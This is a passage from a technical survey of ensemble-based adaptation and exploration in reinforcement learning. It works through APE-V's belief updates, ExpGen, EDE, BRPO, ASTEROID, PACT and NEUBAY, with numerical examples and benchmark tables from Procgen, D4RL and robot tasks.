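In the two-switch game, the policy that tries switch 1 when undecided and then follows the evidence earns 10 in A and $-2 + 0.9 \times 10 = 7$ in B. Staying for one step before starting is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ in A and $0.9 \times 7 = 6.3$ in B, an average of 7.65. Flipping switch 1 immediately is worth 10 in A and 7 in B, an average of 8.5. The average is now right for both actions, and flipping has the higher one, so the agent flips switch 1.

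The value networks need the belief as an input, just as the policy does. Suppose the agent currently stays whenever it is undecided. A value function that takes only the state does not account for the policy behaving differently after a flip, so it assigns a flip its immediate average reward of −0.5, and the agent keeps staying. With the belief as input, the flip's value is 8.5, because a flip makes the agent certain and the policy already earns 1 per step when the agent is certain.

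### Updating the belief without a model

Bayes' rule needs $p_M(r,s' \mid s,a)$, the probability of what just happened under each candidate. Value networks do not supply it. Ni and colleagues get such predictions from an ensemble of learned environment models, while APE-V uses a substitute. If a member's value estimates describe the true environment, its estimate before a step should match the reward plus its discounted estimate afterwards. The mismatch is the member's prediction error,

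$$\delta_k = \hat Q_k(s,b,a) - \big(r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[\hat Q_k(s',b,a')\big]\big),$$

and the algorithm uses $-\delta_k^2$ in place of the logarithm of the probability. The update is then

$$b'_k = \frac{b_k\,e^{-\delta_k^2}}{\sum_j b_j\,e^{-\delta_j^2}}.$$

Suppose two members have equal weights and their errors on the latest step are 0.2 and 1.5. The factors are $e^{-0.04} = 0.961$ and $e^{-2.25} = 0.105$. Dividing each by their sum, 1.066, gives new weights of about 0.90 and 0.10. If the next step produces the same errors, the weights become about 0.99 and 0.01, because the squared errors add up over the episode.

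The substitute detects only a mismatch between successive estimates, so a member that is wrong by the same amount everywhere barely registers. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a network that overestimates every value by 10 has a mismatch of just 0.1. The substitute also can't distinguish two candidates that predict different next states of equal value.

Another weakness is that the formula uses the old belief $b$ for the state after the step, since the new one is not yet available. In the two-switch game, suppose the networks are exact and a flip of switch 1 pays 1. This can only happen in A, so Bayes' rule would put all the weight there. For member A, which predicted 10, the formula gives $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$, an error of 0. For member B, which predicted 7, it gives $1 + 0.9 \times 7 = 7.3$, an error of only −0.3, although B was wrong about the reward by 3. The weights therefore move toward A, but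 only to 0.52 and 0.48, even though the observation rules out B.

### Sensitivity to the scale of the rewards

Multiplying every reward by 10 changes nothing about a task. The best policy is the same, and so are the probabilities in Bayes' rule. APE-V's prediction errors grow tenfold, however, and their squares a hundredfold:

| Rewards | Errors | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Divided by 10 | 0.02 and 0.15 | 0.506 and 0.494 |
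| Original | 0.2 and 1.5 | 0.90 and 0.10 |
| Multiplied by 10 | 2 and 15 | 1 and about $10^{-96}$ |

The rule $e^{-\delta^2}$ treats each error as normally distributed with a standard deviation of about 0.71, whatever units the rewards come in. If rewards are small, the agent therefore hardly changes the weights in response to errors. If they are large, it puts almost all the weight on the member with the smallest error on the first step. A designer could correct for this by dividing $\delta_k^2$ by the typical squared error on held-out data.

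Neither the published algorithm nor the version on Ghosh and colleagues' conference slides contains such a divisor. The only reward adjustment in their listed settings is in the maze experiment, where they subtract 1 from every reward. This doesn't rescale the rewards, but it makes a wasted step count much more against a member that failed to predict it, whether or not that was its purpose. In the original mazes, the mouse gets 10 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise. Suppose a member misses a wall and predicts that a move will bring the mouse closer to the cheese, but the mouse stays where it was. If the member values that position at $v$, its error with the original rewards is $v - 0.99v$, at most 0.1. Against a member that knew about the wall, it would take about 300 bumps to cut its weight from 50% to 5%. With the shifted rewards, the error is $v - (-1 + 0.99v) = 1 + 0.01v$, or about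 1, and three bumps are enough.

On tasks with large returns, the weights can instead concentrate on one member too quickly. If values are around 300 and two members are off by 1% and 2%, their errors are 3 and 6, and one step reduces the second member's weight to about $10^{-12}$.

### Training and acting

Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a recorded transition $(s,a,r,s')$ from the dataset, and a random belief $b$.
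2. Compute each member's prediction error on the transition and, from the errors, the next belief $b'$.
3. Move each value network $\hat Q_k(s,b,a)$ towards its own target, $r + \gamma\,\hat Q_k(s',b',a')$, where the policy chooses $a'$ given $s'$ and $b'$.
4. Move the policy towards actions with a high weighted value, $\sum_k b_k\,\hat Q_k(s,b,a)$.

At test time the networks are fixed, and the weights start each episode equal. At each step, the agent chooses an action given the state and the weights, observes the result and updates the weights.

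Step 1 needs random beliefs because the recorded data don't include beliefs, and the agent may face any belief at test time. The distribution of these beliefs is a hyperparameter. In the locked-doors experiment, it favoured beliefs that put most of the weight on one of the five members, so the equal weights that start every test episode were rare in training.

Step 2 departs from the derivation in a way that could limit what the agent learns. In the Bellman equation, the next state comes from candidate $M$'s own environment, so different candidates lead to different observations and beliefs. In the algorithm, all members learn from the same recorded next state. As they all learn to predict it well, their errors shrink together and $b'$ stays close to $b$. Most of the training examples in which the belief changes therefore occur while the networks are still inaccurate, and experiments are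 needed to show whether these are enough. The two-switch game is an extreme case, because a dataset that included one flip would reveal the environment, and a dataset without flips would contain no reward that changes the belief.

### Locked doors

Ghosh and colleagues simulated the room with four doors. The images came from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and showed an aeroplane, a car, a ship or a truck. The agent saw the image and its own position, could move in four directions and had 50 steps to get out. The ensemble had five value networks.

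APE-V had the highest success rate. An ablation tested how much of this came from training for adaptation. It used five separately trained networks with no belief input, and updated the weight given to each only at test time. It did much better than agents that do not adapt, but not as well as full APE-V. Anyone who already has an ensemble of value networks can therefore get most of the benefit without training for adaptation.

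Full training also appears to make the agent take distance into account. The fully trained agent tended to try nearby doors first, whereas the agent that adapted only at test time went from the most likely door to the least likely. Ghosh and colleagues saw this difference by watching the agents but did not measure it. Going from most to least likely was optimal in the guessing game because every guess carried the same penalty. Here the agent has to walk to each door, so trying a nearby one first can be faster. Suppose one door is 3 steps away with a 40% chance of being open, another is 10 steps away with a 60% chance, and the two are 12 steps apart. Starting with the nearer door takes 10.2 steps on average, and starting with the likelier one takes 14.8.

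The pessimistic agent rated each action by the members' average value minus a penalty for their disagreement, and did worse than a single network. It often stopped before trying any door. When one member gave a high value to going right and a low value to going up, and another did the reverse, both moves got a large penalty. Standing still was neutral for both members, so it got the highest rating. Pessimism failed the same way in the two-switch game, but this task was not designed with extreme penalties to make it fail.

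The most telling comparison groups the test images by how many of the five networks classified them correctly. Pessimism did badly when even a few networks were wrong, because their low values for the correct door increased the penalty on that door. Plain averaging worked until most of the networks were wrong, and APE-V often succeeded when only one was correct.

One correct member can come to outweigh four wrong ones. Suppose two members favour door 1, two favour door 2, and the fifth correctly favours door 3. Each starts with a weight of 0.2. The agent pushes at door 1, and each failed push gives the two members that favoured it an error of 1, while the other three had predicted the failure. After two pushes, the weight of each wrong member has fallen to $0.2 \times e^{-2} = 0.027$ before rescaling. The agent moves on to door 2, where the same thing happens. The fifth member now has $0.2/(0.2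 + 4 \times 0.027)$, or 65% of the total weight, so the agent goes to door 3. An averaging agent would still be at the first door it chose. The reweighting helps here because trying a wrong door takes only a few steps and the failure is unmistakable. If the first wrong door killed the agent, the fifth member's correct prediction would not help.

### Procgen mazes from recorded data

Mazes are a harder test because the agent has to interpret a whole picture, and one misreading affects many steps. Ghosh and colleagues made an offline version of the Procgen game by placing the mouse at every position in every training maze and recording the result of moving in each of the four directions. The data thus covered the training mazes completely, and all the remaining uncertainty concerned new ones. The ensemble had only two members. The success rates are averages over four runs:

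| Agent | 200 mazes, training | 200 mazes, new | 1,000 mazes, training | 1,000 mazes, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Pessimistic ensemble | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| APE-V | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.79 |

All three agents solve the training mazes about equally well, so the gain on new mazes does not come from learning the training mazes better. With 200 training mazes, the improvement from 0.24 to 0.31 is larger than the reported margins of 0.02 and 0.04. With 1,000, the results overlap within their margins of 0.03 and 0.04, and four runs are too few to be confident of the difference. Going from 200 to 1,000 training mazes helped far more than adaptation did, raising the single network's success rate by 51 percentage points.

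An ensemble of two gives the agent little choice. If each member solved 24% of new mazes and their failures were independent, at least one would succeed in $1 - 0.76^2$, or 42%, of them. This is not a strict limit, since an agent that changes its weights along the way can combine one member's start with the other's finish. APE-V solved 31%. Either the members fail in many of the same mazes or the belief update often doesn't find the better member in time, and the published results do not show which. The pessimistic ensemble had the same number of networks and gained nothing, so extra networks alone do not explain the result.

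### Small gains on D4RL

Ghosh and colleagues compared APE-V with SAC-N on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets whose best-known tasks involve simulated robots that walk, run or hop. They again averaged normalised scores over four runs. "Medium" datasets come from a moderately good policy, and "medium-replay" datasets come from the training history of such a policy.

| Dataset | SAC-N | APE-V |
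|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 67.5 | 69.1 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 63.9 | 64.6 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 101.8 | 98.5 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.9 | 90.3 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 78.7 | 82.9 |

The average gain over these five is about 1 point. Ghosh and colleagues call the two methods equivalent on datasets that mix in expert data, though APE-V's averages were 1.3 to 6.0 points lower on all three robots.

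They attribute this to the datasets, which rarely leave the agent with several clearly different hypotheses to choose between. In the city example, if no recorded trip had used the side street, an adaptive agent would have no reason to prefer it and would do no better than a pessimistic one.

The design of APE-V's ensemble for these tasks may also have limited the gain. Each member was a SAC-N agent with a different $N$, the number of networks over which it takes the minimum. A larger $N$ makes an agent more pessimistic, so updating the belief changed the agent's degree of pessimism more than its guess about how the robot moves. *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adjusts pessimism explicitly. Its algorithm learns a lower bound on the value for every level of confidence, and the agent adjusts the level during the episode. In APE-V's D4RL version,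 the policy was also a weighted mixture of the members' separate policies, so it couldn't favor a compromise action that had low probability under all of them.

Even so, there is evidence that changing the weights had an effect. On Walker2d with medium data, Ghosh and colleagues put all the weight on one member for the whole episode, testing each member in turn. The members' scores differed slightly, and APE-V scored higher than all of them. On this dataset, adapting within the episode therefore did better on average than committing to one member in advance, whether a particular member or one chosen at random.

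The benchmark is poorly suited to measuring this. In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) point out that offline benchmarks rarely test whether a policy can improve through interaction. They propose using datasets in which valuable actions are rare or missing, and scoring the agent over several episodes in the same environment, where it can use what it learned in earlier episodes. APE-V as published would have to be changed for such a test, because it discards its weights after every episode.

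## Adding actions that gather information

In the locked-doors task, evidence was easy to get because every push at a door tested the ensemble members' predictions. In a large maze, the evidence that would settle a disagreement between members may be many steps away, and an agent that only reweights its members has no particular reason to go there. Some methods therefore give the agent a separate way to explore.

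### Why random steps explore poorly

When ensemble members disagree, the simplest response is to take a random action. LEEP does something similar, since its merged policy spreads probability over the members' different choices. But a random walk keeps revisiting the same places. For example, in the corridor with one hidden exit, a memoryless agent needed at least 5,000 steps on average, while an adaptive one needed 200.

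The agent also tends to undo random steps. After one, the ensemble members may agree again and choose an action that leads straight back to where they disagreed.

Zisselman and colleagues tested an ensemble that took random actions when its members disagreed. On Procgen's Maze, replacing those random actions with actions from a policy trained to explore raised the share of new mazes solved from 62% to 82%.

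### A policy trained to visit new places

The exploring policy ignores the game's own reward. It learns to maximise the entropy of the states it visits,

$$H(d) = -\sum_s d(s)\log d(s),$$

where $d(s)$ is the share of the episode that the agent spends in state $s$. The entropy is highest when the agent spends equal time everywhere. Nobody can count visits to states that are images, but one can estimate how crowded a region is from the distances between the screens the agent has seen. This leads to a reward for each step:

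$$r_I(s_t) = \log\big\lVert s_t^{\downarrow} - s_t^{k\text{-NN},\downarrow}\big\rVert_2.$$

Here $s_t^{\downarrow}$ is the current screen, averaged down from 64 by 64 pixels to 21 by 21, and $s_t^{k\text{-NN},\downarrow}$ is the $k$-th most similar earlier screen from the same episode. With $k = 2$, which Zisselman and colleagues chose, the agent's first return to a familiar spot reduces the reward only slightly. On a second return, the reward drops sharply because the episode already contains two almost identical screens.

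The exploring policy needs a memory, because whether a place is new depends on where the agent has already been. In Maze, the policy reached over 90% of the exploration score achieved by always following the right-hand wall, and it covered the entire maze in 70% of cases. It also learned to avoid the goal, because reaching the goal ends the episode and stops the exploration reward, so it can't solve mazes by itself.

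It is useful because it works almost as well in new mazes as in the ones it trained on. With 200 training levels, its score was 1.7% lower in new mazes than in training mazes, while the score of a policy trained on the game's reward was 38.8% lower. The corresponding drops were 8.5% and 27.5% in Jumper, and 4.3% and 13.1% in Miner.

The exact percentages are not very meaningful. The exploration score is a sum of logarithms, so measuring pixel brightness on a different scale would add a constant to the score at every step and change the percentage. In a separate test on Maze, the drop was 7.7% at $k = 2$ and up to 19.7% at other values. Even so, all these figures are far below 38.8%, and exploring had the smaller drop in every Procgen game except Ninja.

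A plausible reason is that good exploration doesn't depend on where the goal is. Following the walls works in every maze, unlike a memorised route. Giving an agent memory isn't enough for it to learn such a strategy. Zisselman and colleagues trained an agent with memory on the game's reward in 128 mazes, with the walls and the goal invisible. It solved 85% of the training mazes but did about as well as a random policy in new ones, because it had memorised routes through the training mazes instead of learning a general way to search.

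### ExpGen step by step

Zisselman and colleagues' algorithm, ExpGen, combines the exploring policy with an ensemble:

1. Train one exploring policy, with a memory, on the reward $r_I$.
2. Train ten ordinary memoryless policies on the game's reward, using PPO without any penalty for disagreement.
3. At each step of a test episode, let each of the ten draw an action.
4. If enough of them draw the same action, take it.
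5. Otherwise, let the exploring policy act for a random number of steps. After each step, there is a 50% chance that it stops.
6. Return to the vote.

The random number of steps prevents loops. Suppose the exploring policy moves the agent to a neighboring cell, where the ensemble agrees on going back. If exploration always lasted one step, the agent could alternate between the two cells until time ran out. With a random length, half of the exploratory runs last at least two steps, and the chance that ten in a row stop after one is below 0.1%. A larger trap takes longer to escape. If the agent has to get five steps away before the ensemble stops sending it back, only one run in 16 is long enough.

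The number of votes required is 6 out of 10 in Maze and 8 in Heist. Members draw their actions at random, so they can agree by chance. If all ten give left and right equal probability, at least six will pick the same direction in 75% of steps, but at least eight will in only 11%. In five games, including StarPilot and FruitBot, the threshold is 1, which any single vote meets, so the exploring policy never acts.

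ExpGen can't help when most members choose the same wrong action, because it then takes that action instead of exploring. Its members also have no memory, so they can't learn from failure during an episode, whereas APE-V would give less weight to members whose predictions had been wrong.

### Large gains in two games and none in many others

ExpGen solved 83% of new levels in Maze (a score of 8.3) and 74% in Heist (7.4), where the agent has to find keys. PPO solved 56% and 24%, and LEEP scored between the two. ExpGen also beat PPO on Jumper, scoring 6.7 to PPO's 5.8.

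ExpGen's ten members and exploring policy each trained for 25 million steps, or 275 million in total, eleven times as many as PPO or LEEP. But doubling the training steps for PPO and LEEP on Maze raised their test scores by only about 0.2, to 5.8 and 6.8, so a lack of steps probably doesn't explain the gap.

In many other games, exploring at test time brought no gain. ExpGen and PPO both scored 26.2 on FruitBot, and their scores were within 0.3 points on CoinRun, BossFight, CaveFlyer and Miner. ExpGen scored lower than PPO on Plunder (5.5 against 7.8) and Leaper (4.0 against 4.9). It scored higher on StarPilot (31.0 against 24.9), but the exploring policy never acts there, so that gain must come from the vote.

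Exploration helps most when an agent misreads one part of a level but would read another part correctly. If an unfamiliar background confuses the agent everywhere, moving elsewhere doesn't help. Methods that teach the agent to ignore such details do better in games where this happens, and designers can combine them with ExpGen.

Zisselman and colleagues also tested whether one network could do both jobs. They trained a single policy on Maze with the reward

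$$r_{\text{total}} = \beta\, r_I + (1-\beta)\, r_{\text{ext}},$$

where $r_{\text{ext}}$ is the game's reward, and tried values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.9 with several discount factors. The best combination, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, beat plain PPO, but every combination did worse than ExpGen. The two rewards conflict at the goal, since one pays the agent for getting there and the other for staying away. A fixed $\beta$ sets the same compromise everywhere, while the vote in ExpGen chooses between the two aims state by state.

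### Exploring during training instead

An ensemble can also direct exploration before the agent meets a new level. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) illustrates this with a five-by-five grid. In training, the agent always starts in one corner, with the goal at the other end of the same row. At test, it starts in a different corner. An agent that explores by occasional random moves learns the direct route along the row but little about the other cells, so it often does badly from the new start. An agent that prefers actions it has rarely tried learns the whole grid, including cells it didn't need in training, and reliably finds the best route from the new start.

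Their algorithm for larger problems, EDE, uses an ensemble of value networks that share their image-processing layers. Each member predicts a distribution of returns for every action, given as a list of quantiles. If $\theta_{ij}$ is member $i$'s estimate of quantile $j$, the epistemic uncertainty is the variance between members, averaged over the quantiles:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{epi}} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(\theta_{ij}-\bar\theta_j\big)^2.$$

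If two ensemble members both predict a return of 0 or 10 with equal probability, $\sigma^2_{\text{epi}}$ is zero because they agree, even though the return is uncertain. If one predicts exactly 4 and the other exactly 6, $\sigma^2_{\text{epi}}$ is 1. During training, the agent takes the action with the highest $Q + \varphi\,\sigma_{\text{epi}}$, where $\varphi$ sets how much it explores. Several copies of the agent collect data in parallel with different values of $\varphi$, so some continue to explore after the others have settled on a good policy.

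Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty matters when there are many levels. The same action on similar screens can lead to different returns in different levels, and this spread remains however often the agent tries the action. An agent that explores wherever returns vary will keep repeating such actions. When Jiang and colleagues used total uncertainty instead of only the epistemic part, test performance was much worse.

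On Procgen, EDE's median normalised score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the value-learning algorithm it extends. With five members, it ran about 2.4 times slower. Its strengths are almost the opposite of ExpGen's, as these test scores show:

| Game | PPO | ExpGen | EDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 8.3 | 3.4 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 7.4 | 1.5 |
| Miner | 7.8 | 8.0 | 0.7 |
| BigFish | 2.9 | 6.0 | 22.1 |
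| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 2.9 | 13.3 |

Jiang and colleagues tuned EDE's settings on BigFish, which may have inflated its score there. On Maze and Miner, EDE also did badly in the training levels, scoring 5.7 and 1.1, so its main problem was learning those games at all. Jiang and colleagues note that both games require long-range planning, which value-based methods handle poorly. Zisselman and colleagues wrote that every method they knew of did poorly on Dodgeball, but EDE, from the same year, is an exception. It scored 15.9 in the training levels, compared with about 6 for PPO, so the other methods had probably seen too little of what can happen in the game.

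### Correcting experts that never look for information

An agent that can identify what information it lacks can do better than one that explores for its own sake. *Bayesian Residual Policy Optimization* (Lee, Hou and colleagues, 2020) starts from an ensemble of experts, each of which solves one possible environment as if it were certain to be the true one. Because of that assumed certainty, the experts never take actions just to gather information.

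Their example is a branching path with $N$ endpoints. One endpoint has a pot of gold with a reward of 100, and each of the others has a tiger with a penalty of 10. At the start, the agent can find out where the gold is for a penalty of 0.1. Every expert walks directly to its own endpoint. With eight endpoints, following a randomly chosen expert gives an average reward of $(100-70)/8 = 3.75$, while finding out where the gold is first gives 99.9. Weighting the experts cannot produce the sensing action because none of them takes it, which is also why weighting the map-reading policies never makes the robot zookeeper peek.

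Lee and colleagues' algorithm, BRPO, adds a learned correction to the ensemble's recommendation. If the weighted experts recommend $a_e$, the agent takes

$$a = a_e + a_r,$$

where a network chooses $a_r$ given the state, the belief and $a_e$. PPO trains this network in environments drawn from the prior. The experts stay fixed, so from the network's side the task is an ordinary decision process in which something shifts every action by $a_e$. An idealised form of PPO never makes a policy worse in such a process, and Lee and colleagues prove that the guarantee carries over to the combined agent. The network starts from the experts' skill and mainly has to learn when to gather information and when to play safe.

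The researchers tested BRPO on six simulated robot tasks. In one of them, a maze with ten possible goals, a noisy sensor measures the distance to the true goal and becomes more accurate as the robot gets closer. BRPO succeeded every time, with an average return of 465.7. A plain ensemble that the researchers hand-tuned to use the sensor for the first 150 of 750 steps averaged 416.3 and succeeded 96.3% of the time. BRPO learned to use the sensor where the routes to different goals split. Two earlier methods that received the belief or the most likely environment, but no expert advice, learned nothing useful in this maze without an extra reward for gaining information.

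BRPO requires a list of the possible environments, experts to solve them, and a rule for updating the belief from observations. A robot designer may have all three, but nobody has them for Procgen, where the uncertainty is about how unseen images relate to good actions.

### Distilling an expert into one policy with memory

ExpGen and BRPO both run several policies at test time, but *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (Poddar, Bao and colleagues, 2026) uses no ensemble. Its method, ASTEROID, trains a single student network with a memory to imitate an expert that can see the hidden information, such as an object's position. Imitation alone would fail because the expert never has to search, so a student that copies the expert's routes guesses one location after another without ruling any out.

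In ASTEROID, the student first attempts the task without the hidden information, and the expert then solves the same task. The student learns to predict the expert's actions from the record of its own attempts. The process repeats with longer and longer records. Suppose the goal is behind one of three doors and the student has already tried door A without success. The expert always goes to B or C in this case, so the student learns to choose between those two. If B fails as well, the expert always goes to C. A student that has learned this needs two attempts on average, compared with three for one that guesses afresh each time.

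Poddar and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the student's choices match Thompson sampling with a belief that it updates after every attempt. This strategy is good but not Bayes-optimal. For the clothing image in the guessing game, drawing each guess from the updated belief leads to 0.88 wrong guesses on average, while trying the labels in order of probability leads to 0.60.

Across eleven environments, they report returns about twice as high as competing methods', with up to 100 times fewer interactions than reinforcement learning. One test used Procgen mazes, but the agent saw only the three-by-three area around it, so the results aren't comparable with ExpGen's. They also tested a real robot arm that had to find and lift a cube with its cameras off. The student's success rate was 40% higher than ordinary imitation's, though each method had only ten trials.

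In another test, a simulated robot had to use a camera on its wrist to find a peg, then insert the peg into a hole. ASTEROID succeeded about 78% of the time, and control programs written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 about 50%. When nothing was hidden, ASTEROID's expert succeeded 90% of the time and Claude's programs 65%. Hiding the information therefore lowered success by similar amounts, 12 percentage points for ASTEROID and 15 for Claude's programs. Most of the gap between them seems to come from skill at handling the peg, although Poddar and colleagues conclude that frontier models still lack the ability to explore.

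A student can learn only what some expert would do. In the branching path with the gold, no expert gives up reward to gather information, so the student would never do so either. To fix this, Poddar and colleagues suggest training a correction on top of the student, which is the same idea that BRPO uses.

### Calling a planner when the policy is unsure

Sometimes the agent has all the information it needs but hasn't worked out what follows from it. *When in Doubt, Plan It Out* (Gavenski, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case with PACT, which combines a PPO policy with a planner based on a small language model (two billion parameters).

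PACT estimates uncertainty with one network instead of an ensemble. It runs the policy network several times with a random selection of units switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout, and measures how far each run's action probabilities are from the average:

$$U(o) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{KL}\big(p_i \,\|\, \bar p\big).$$

This is the same mutual information that Ma and Lee use, with dropout runs in place of candidate environments. The language model generates a plan while the policy acts. If $U$ exceeds 0.1, slightly above its average of 0.09 on validation maps, the agent pauses for a limited time to wait for the plan. A hand-written simulator checks whether the plan is safe and reaches the goal. If the plan passes, the agent follows it to the end unless something unexpected happens, in which case it replans.

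Gavenski and colleagues tested PACT on FrozenLake, a grid where the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. A reward of 1 means that it always gets there:

| Map | PPO alone | PACT |
|---|---|---|
| 6 by 6 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 6 by 6, slippery | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| 8 by 8 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

The language model alone scored between 0.42 and 0.47. On the slippery map, a rival method, SayCan, queried the language model about as often as PACT but for one step at a time, and it scored only 0.53. Checking and following a whole plan therefore seems to matter more than querying the model often. The test doesn't show that a language model is necessary, though. The map is fully visible and the simulator encodes the rules, so an ordinary shortest-path search would solve the two maps that aren't slippery. Planning also can't supply a missing fact, such as which of two identical doors is locked.

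### Steps that cannot be undone

Trial and error works in Maze because a wrong turn only wastes time. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of new levels if it follows its best guess, and in 95% if it first survives 50 exploratory steps. If each of those steps has a 1% chance of killing it, it survives all 50 only 61% of the time, and its overall success rate falls from 60% to 57%. If the risk is 0.1% per step, exploring raises the success rate to 90%.

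Two of Lee and colleagues' mazes show how much the penalty for reaching a wrong goal matters. In the maze with ten goals, the agent loses 50 points for each wrong goal and can keep searching. If the right goal is worth 500 points and time is not a problem, trying the goals in random order leads to an average of 4.5 wrong ones and a return of 275. In a second maze with four goals, the right one is worth 500 points, but the agent loses 500 if it reaches a wrong one, and the episode ends. Picking a goal at random there gives an average return of −250, so the agent has to use its sensor before choosing a goal.

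ExpGen makes no such calculation. Its exploring policy learns some caution, because an episode that ends early earns less exploration reward, but this protects the agent only from dangers that the policy recognises in a new level. Zisselman and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest adding an ensemble of networks that estimate each action's advantage, so that the agent avoids actions that the members agree are bad. If all the members must agree, the agent is exposed to any danger that one of them overlooks, but if one member can rule out an action alone, the agent may stand still, as the pessimistic agent did in front of the locked doors.

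Rewarding an agent for gathering information can make it take more dangerous actions. In another of Lee and colleagues' tasks, a robot has to get through a wall with four doors, each open with probability 0.5. Using a sensor carries a penalty of 1, and crashing into a door carries a penalty of 10 but reveals for certain that the door is closed. The researchers tried adding a bonus of $\epsilon$ times the total change in the robot's belief. Learning the state of one door rules out 8 of the 16 possible combinations and doubles the probability of the rest, a total change of 1. At $\epsilon = 100$, a crash can therefore earn a bonus of 100 for a penalty of 10, and the robot did crash more often. Without the bonus, it drove up to the wall, used the sensor once or twice and went through the nearest open door.

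A simulator can make exploration harmless if it includes the relevant dangers. EDE's risky exploration happens during training, and PACT tests plans before the agent moves. But on the slippery FrozenLake map, PACT's simulator didn't include slipping, so a path beside a hole could pass the safety check. The agent could replan if it slipped to a safe cell, but not if it fell into a hole.

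## Using learned environment models as ensemble members

PACT checked its plans in a hand-written simulator. If nobody knows an environment well enough to write one, a designer can learn many simulators from recorded data. Each ensemble member is a network that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action, so an agent can practise inside it. The designer trains one policy with a memory across all these models. The policy learns from practice what to do after each kind of history, without computing a belief, so its memory replaces the explicit weights used in APE-V.

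### Training in imagined episodes

Ni and colleagues built an offline algorithm of this kind, NEUBAY, whose name is short for "neutral Bayesian". It maximises the average return over the models and neither penalises uncertainty nor rewards it. It works as follows:

1. Train 128 networks on the dataset from different random starting weights, and keep the 100 that best predict held-out data.
2. Take a recorded episode, cut it off at a random step, and let the policy read everything up to that point.
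3. Pick one of the 100 models to continue the episode. The policy chooses actions, and the model supplies the rewards and next states.
4. End the imagined episode when the models disagree too much about the current step, or when it reaches a terminal state or the usual time limit.
5. Train the policy on a mixture of recorded and imagined steps, together with a critic, a network that estimates its returns. Both have a memory.
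6. Repeat steps 2 to 5. At test time all the weights stay fixed, and only the contents of the policy's memory change.

Many earlier methods draw a new model at every imagined step, but NEUBAY keeps the same one for the whole episode. In the two-switch game, if each step used a new random draw of A or B, the first reward would not help the agent predict the second, so the agent would learn to stay, which earns 0. With the same model throughout, the agent can learn to try a switch and use the reward to choose its next action, which earns 8.5.

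### A bandit with an untried arm

Ni and colleagues illustrate the gain with a two-armed bandit. Arm 0 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The dataset has ten episodes of 100 pulls, all of arm 0, so it contains no information about arm 1. After training, the models all predict an average reward of about 0.5 for arm 0, and their predictions differ about ten times more for arm 1 than for arm 0.

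A pessimistic agent subtracts $\lambda U(a)$ from the reward of arm $a$, where $U(a)$ is the standard deviation of the models' predictions and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the estimates for arm 1 are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives a standard deviation of 0.29, and the standard deviation for arm 0 is ten times smaller, about 0.03. If $\lambda$ is above about 1.9, arm 1 looks worse than arm 0 even in a model where it gives a reward every time, so the agent never tries arm 1, whatever its real reward.

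Without the penalty, the agent practises in some models where arm 1 is better and in others where it is worse, so it learns to test the arm first. Ni and colleagues compared both agents on bandits where arm 1 gave a reward with a probability between 0.01 and 0.99. The Bayesian agent collected slightly less reward than the heavily penalised one when arm 1 was worse than arm 0, and clearly more when arm 1 was better.

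A simple hand-written rule gives an idea of the amounts. The agent pulls arm 1 ten times, keeps it if it paid at least five times, and otherwise goes back to arm 0 for the remaining 90 pulls. The average rewards per pull are:

| Chance that arm 1 pays | Always arm 0 | Ten trials, then choose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
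| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

If arm 1 pays either 1% or 99% of the time, the ten trials are worthwhile if the probability of the 99% version is above 9%. The data don't determine this probability. The models' estimates for arm 1 differ only because the networks started from different weights, as in Young's linear case. If the people who collected the data avoided arm 1 because they knew it was bad, the ensemble would overestimate the probability that it is good.

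Ni and colleagues also prove that a Bayes-optimal policy can beat a robust one by a definite margin. Their proof compares how wrong a candidate model $m$ is in the situations a policy $\pi$ reaches with how wrong it is on the data:

$$C(\pi,m)=\frac{\text{average squared error of } m \text{ where } \pi \text{ goes}}{\text{average squared error of } m \text{ on the data}}.$$

Each candidate has a ratio of its squared error where the policy goes to its squared error on the data. The robust analysis uses the largest of these ratios, while the Bayesian analysis averages the numerator and denominator separately over the posterior before dividing. Suppose one candidate has weight 0.9 and a squared error of 0.01 everywhere, and another has weight 0.1, fits the data perfectly, and has a squared error of 0.25 where the policy goes. The second candidate's ratio is infinite, so the robust analysis gives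 no finite bound. The Bayesian ratio is $(0.009+0.025)/0.009$, or about 3.8.

The theorem is an existence result based on a specially constructed bandit, so it doesn't establish how often the Bayesian policy performs better. The Bayesian guarantee also requires data that reasonably cover what both the best policy and the Bayes-optimal policy do, including the Bayes-optimal policy's exploration. Ni and colleagues call this requirement the "price of Bayesianism".

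### Why values become too high without a penalty

The bandit has no states, so it avoids the main difficulty of learning without pessimism. In a longer task, the critic learns from targets that include its own estimate for the policy's next action. The policy favours actions with high estimates, and some of these estimates are high by mistake. If ten actions are all worth 0 and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is 1.54 on average. An agent that could act would try that action, observe a lower return, and correct its estimate. An offline agent can't do this, so the error spreads to earlier steps through the targets. A penalty on unfamiliar actions limits this error, and removing it lets the estimates rise.

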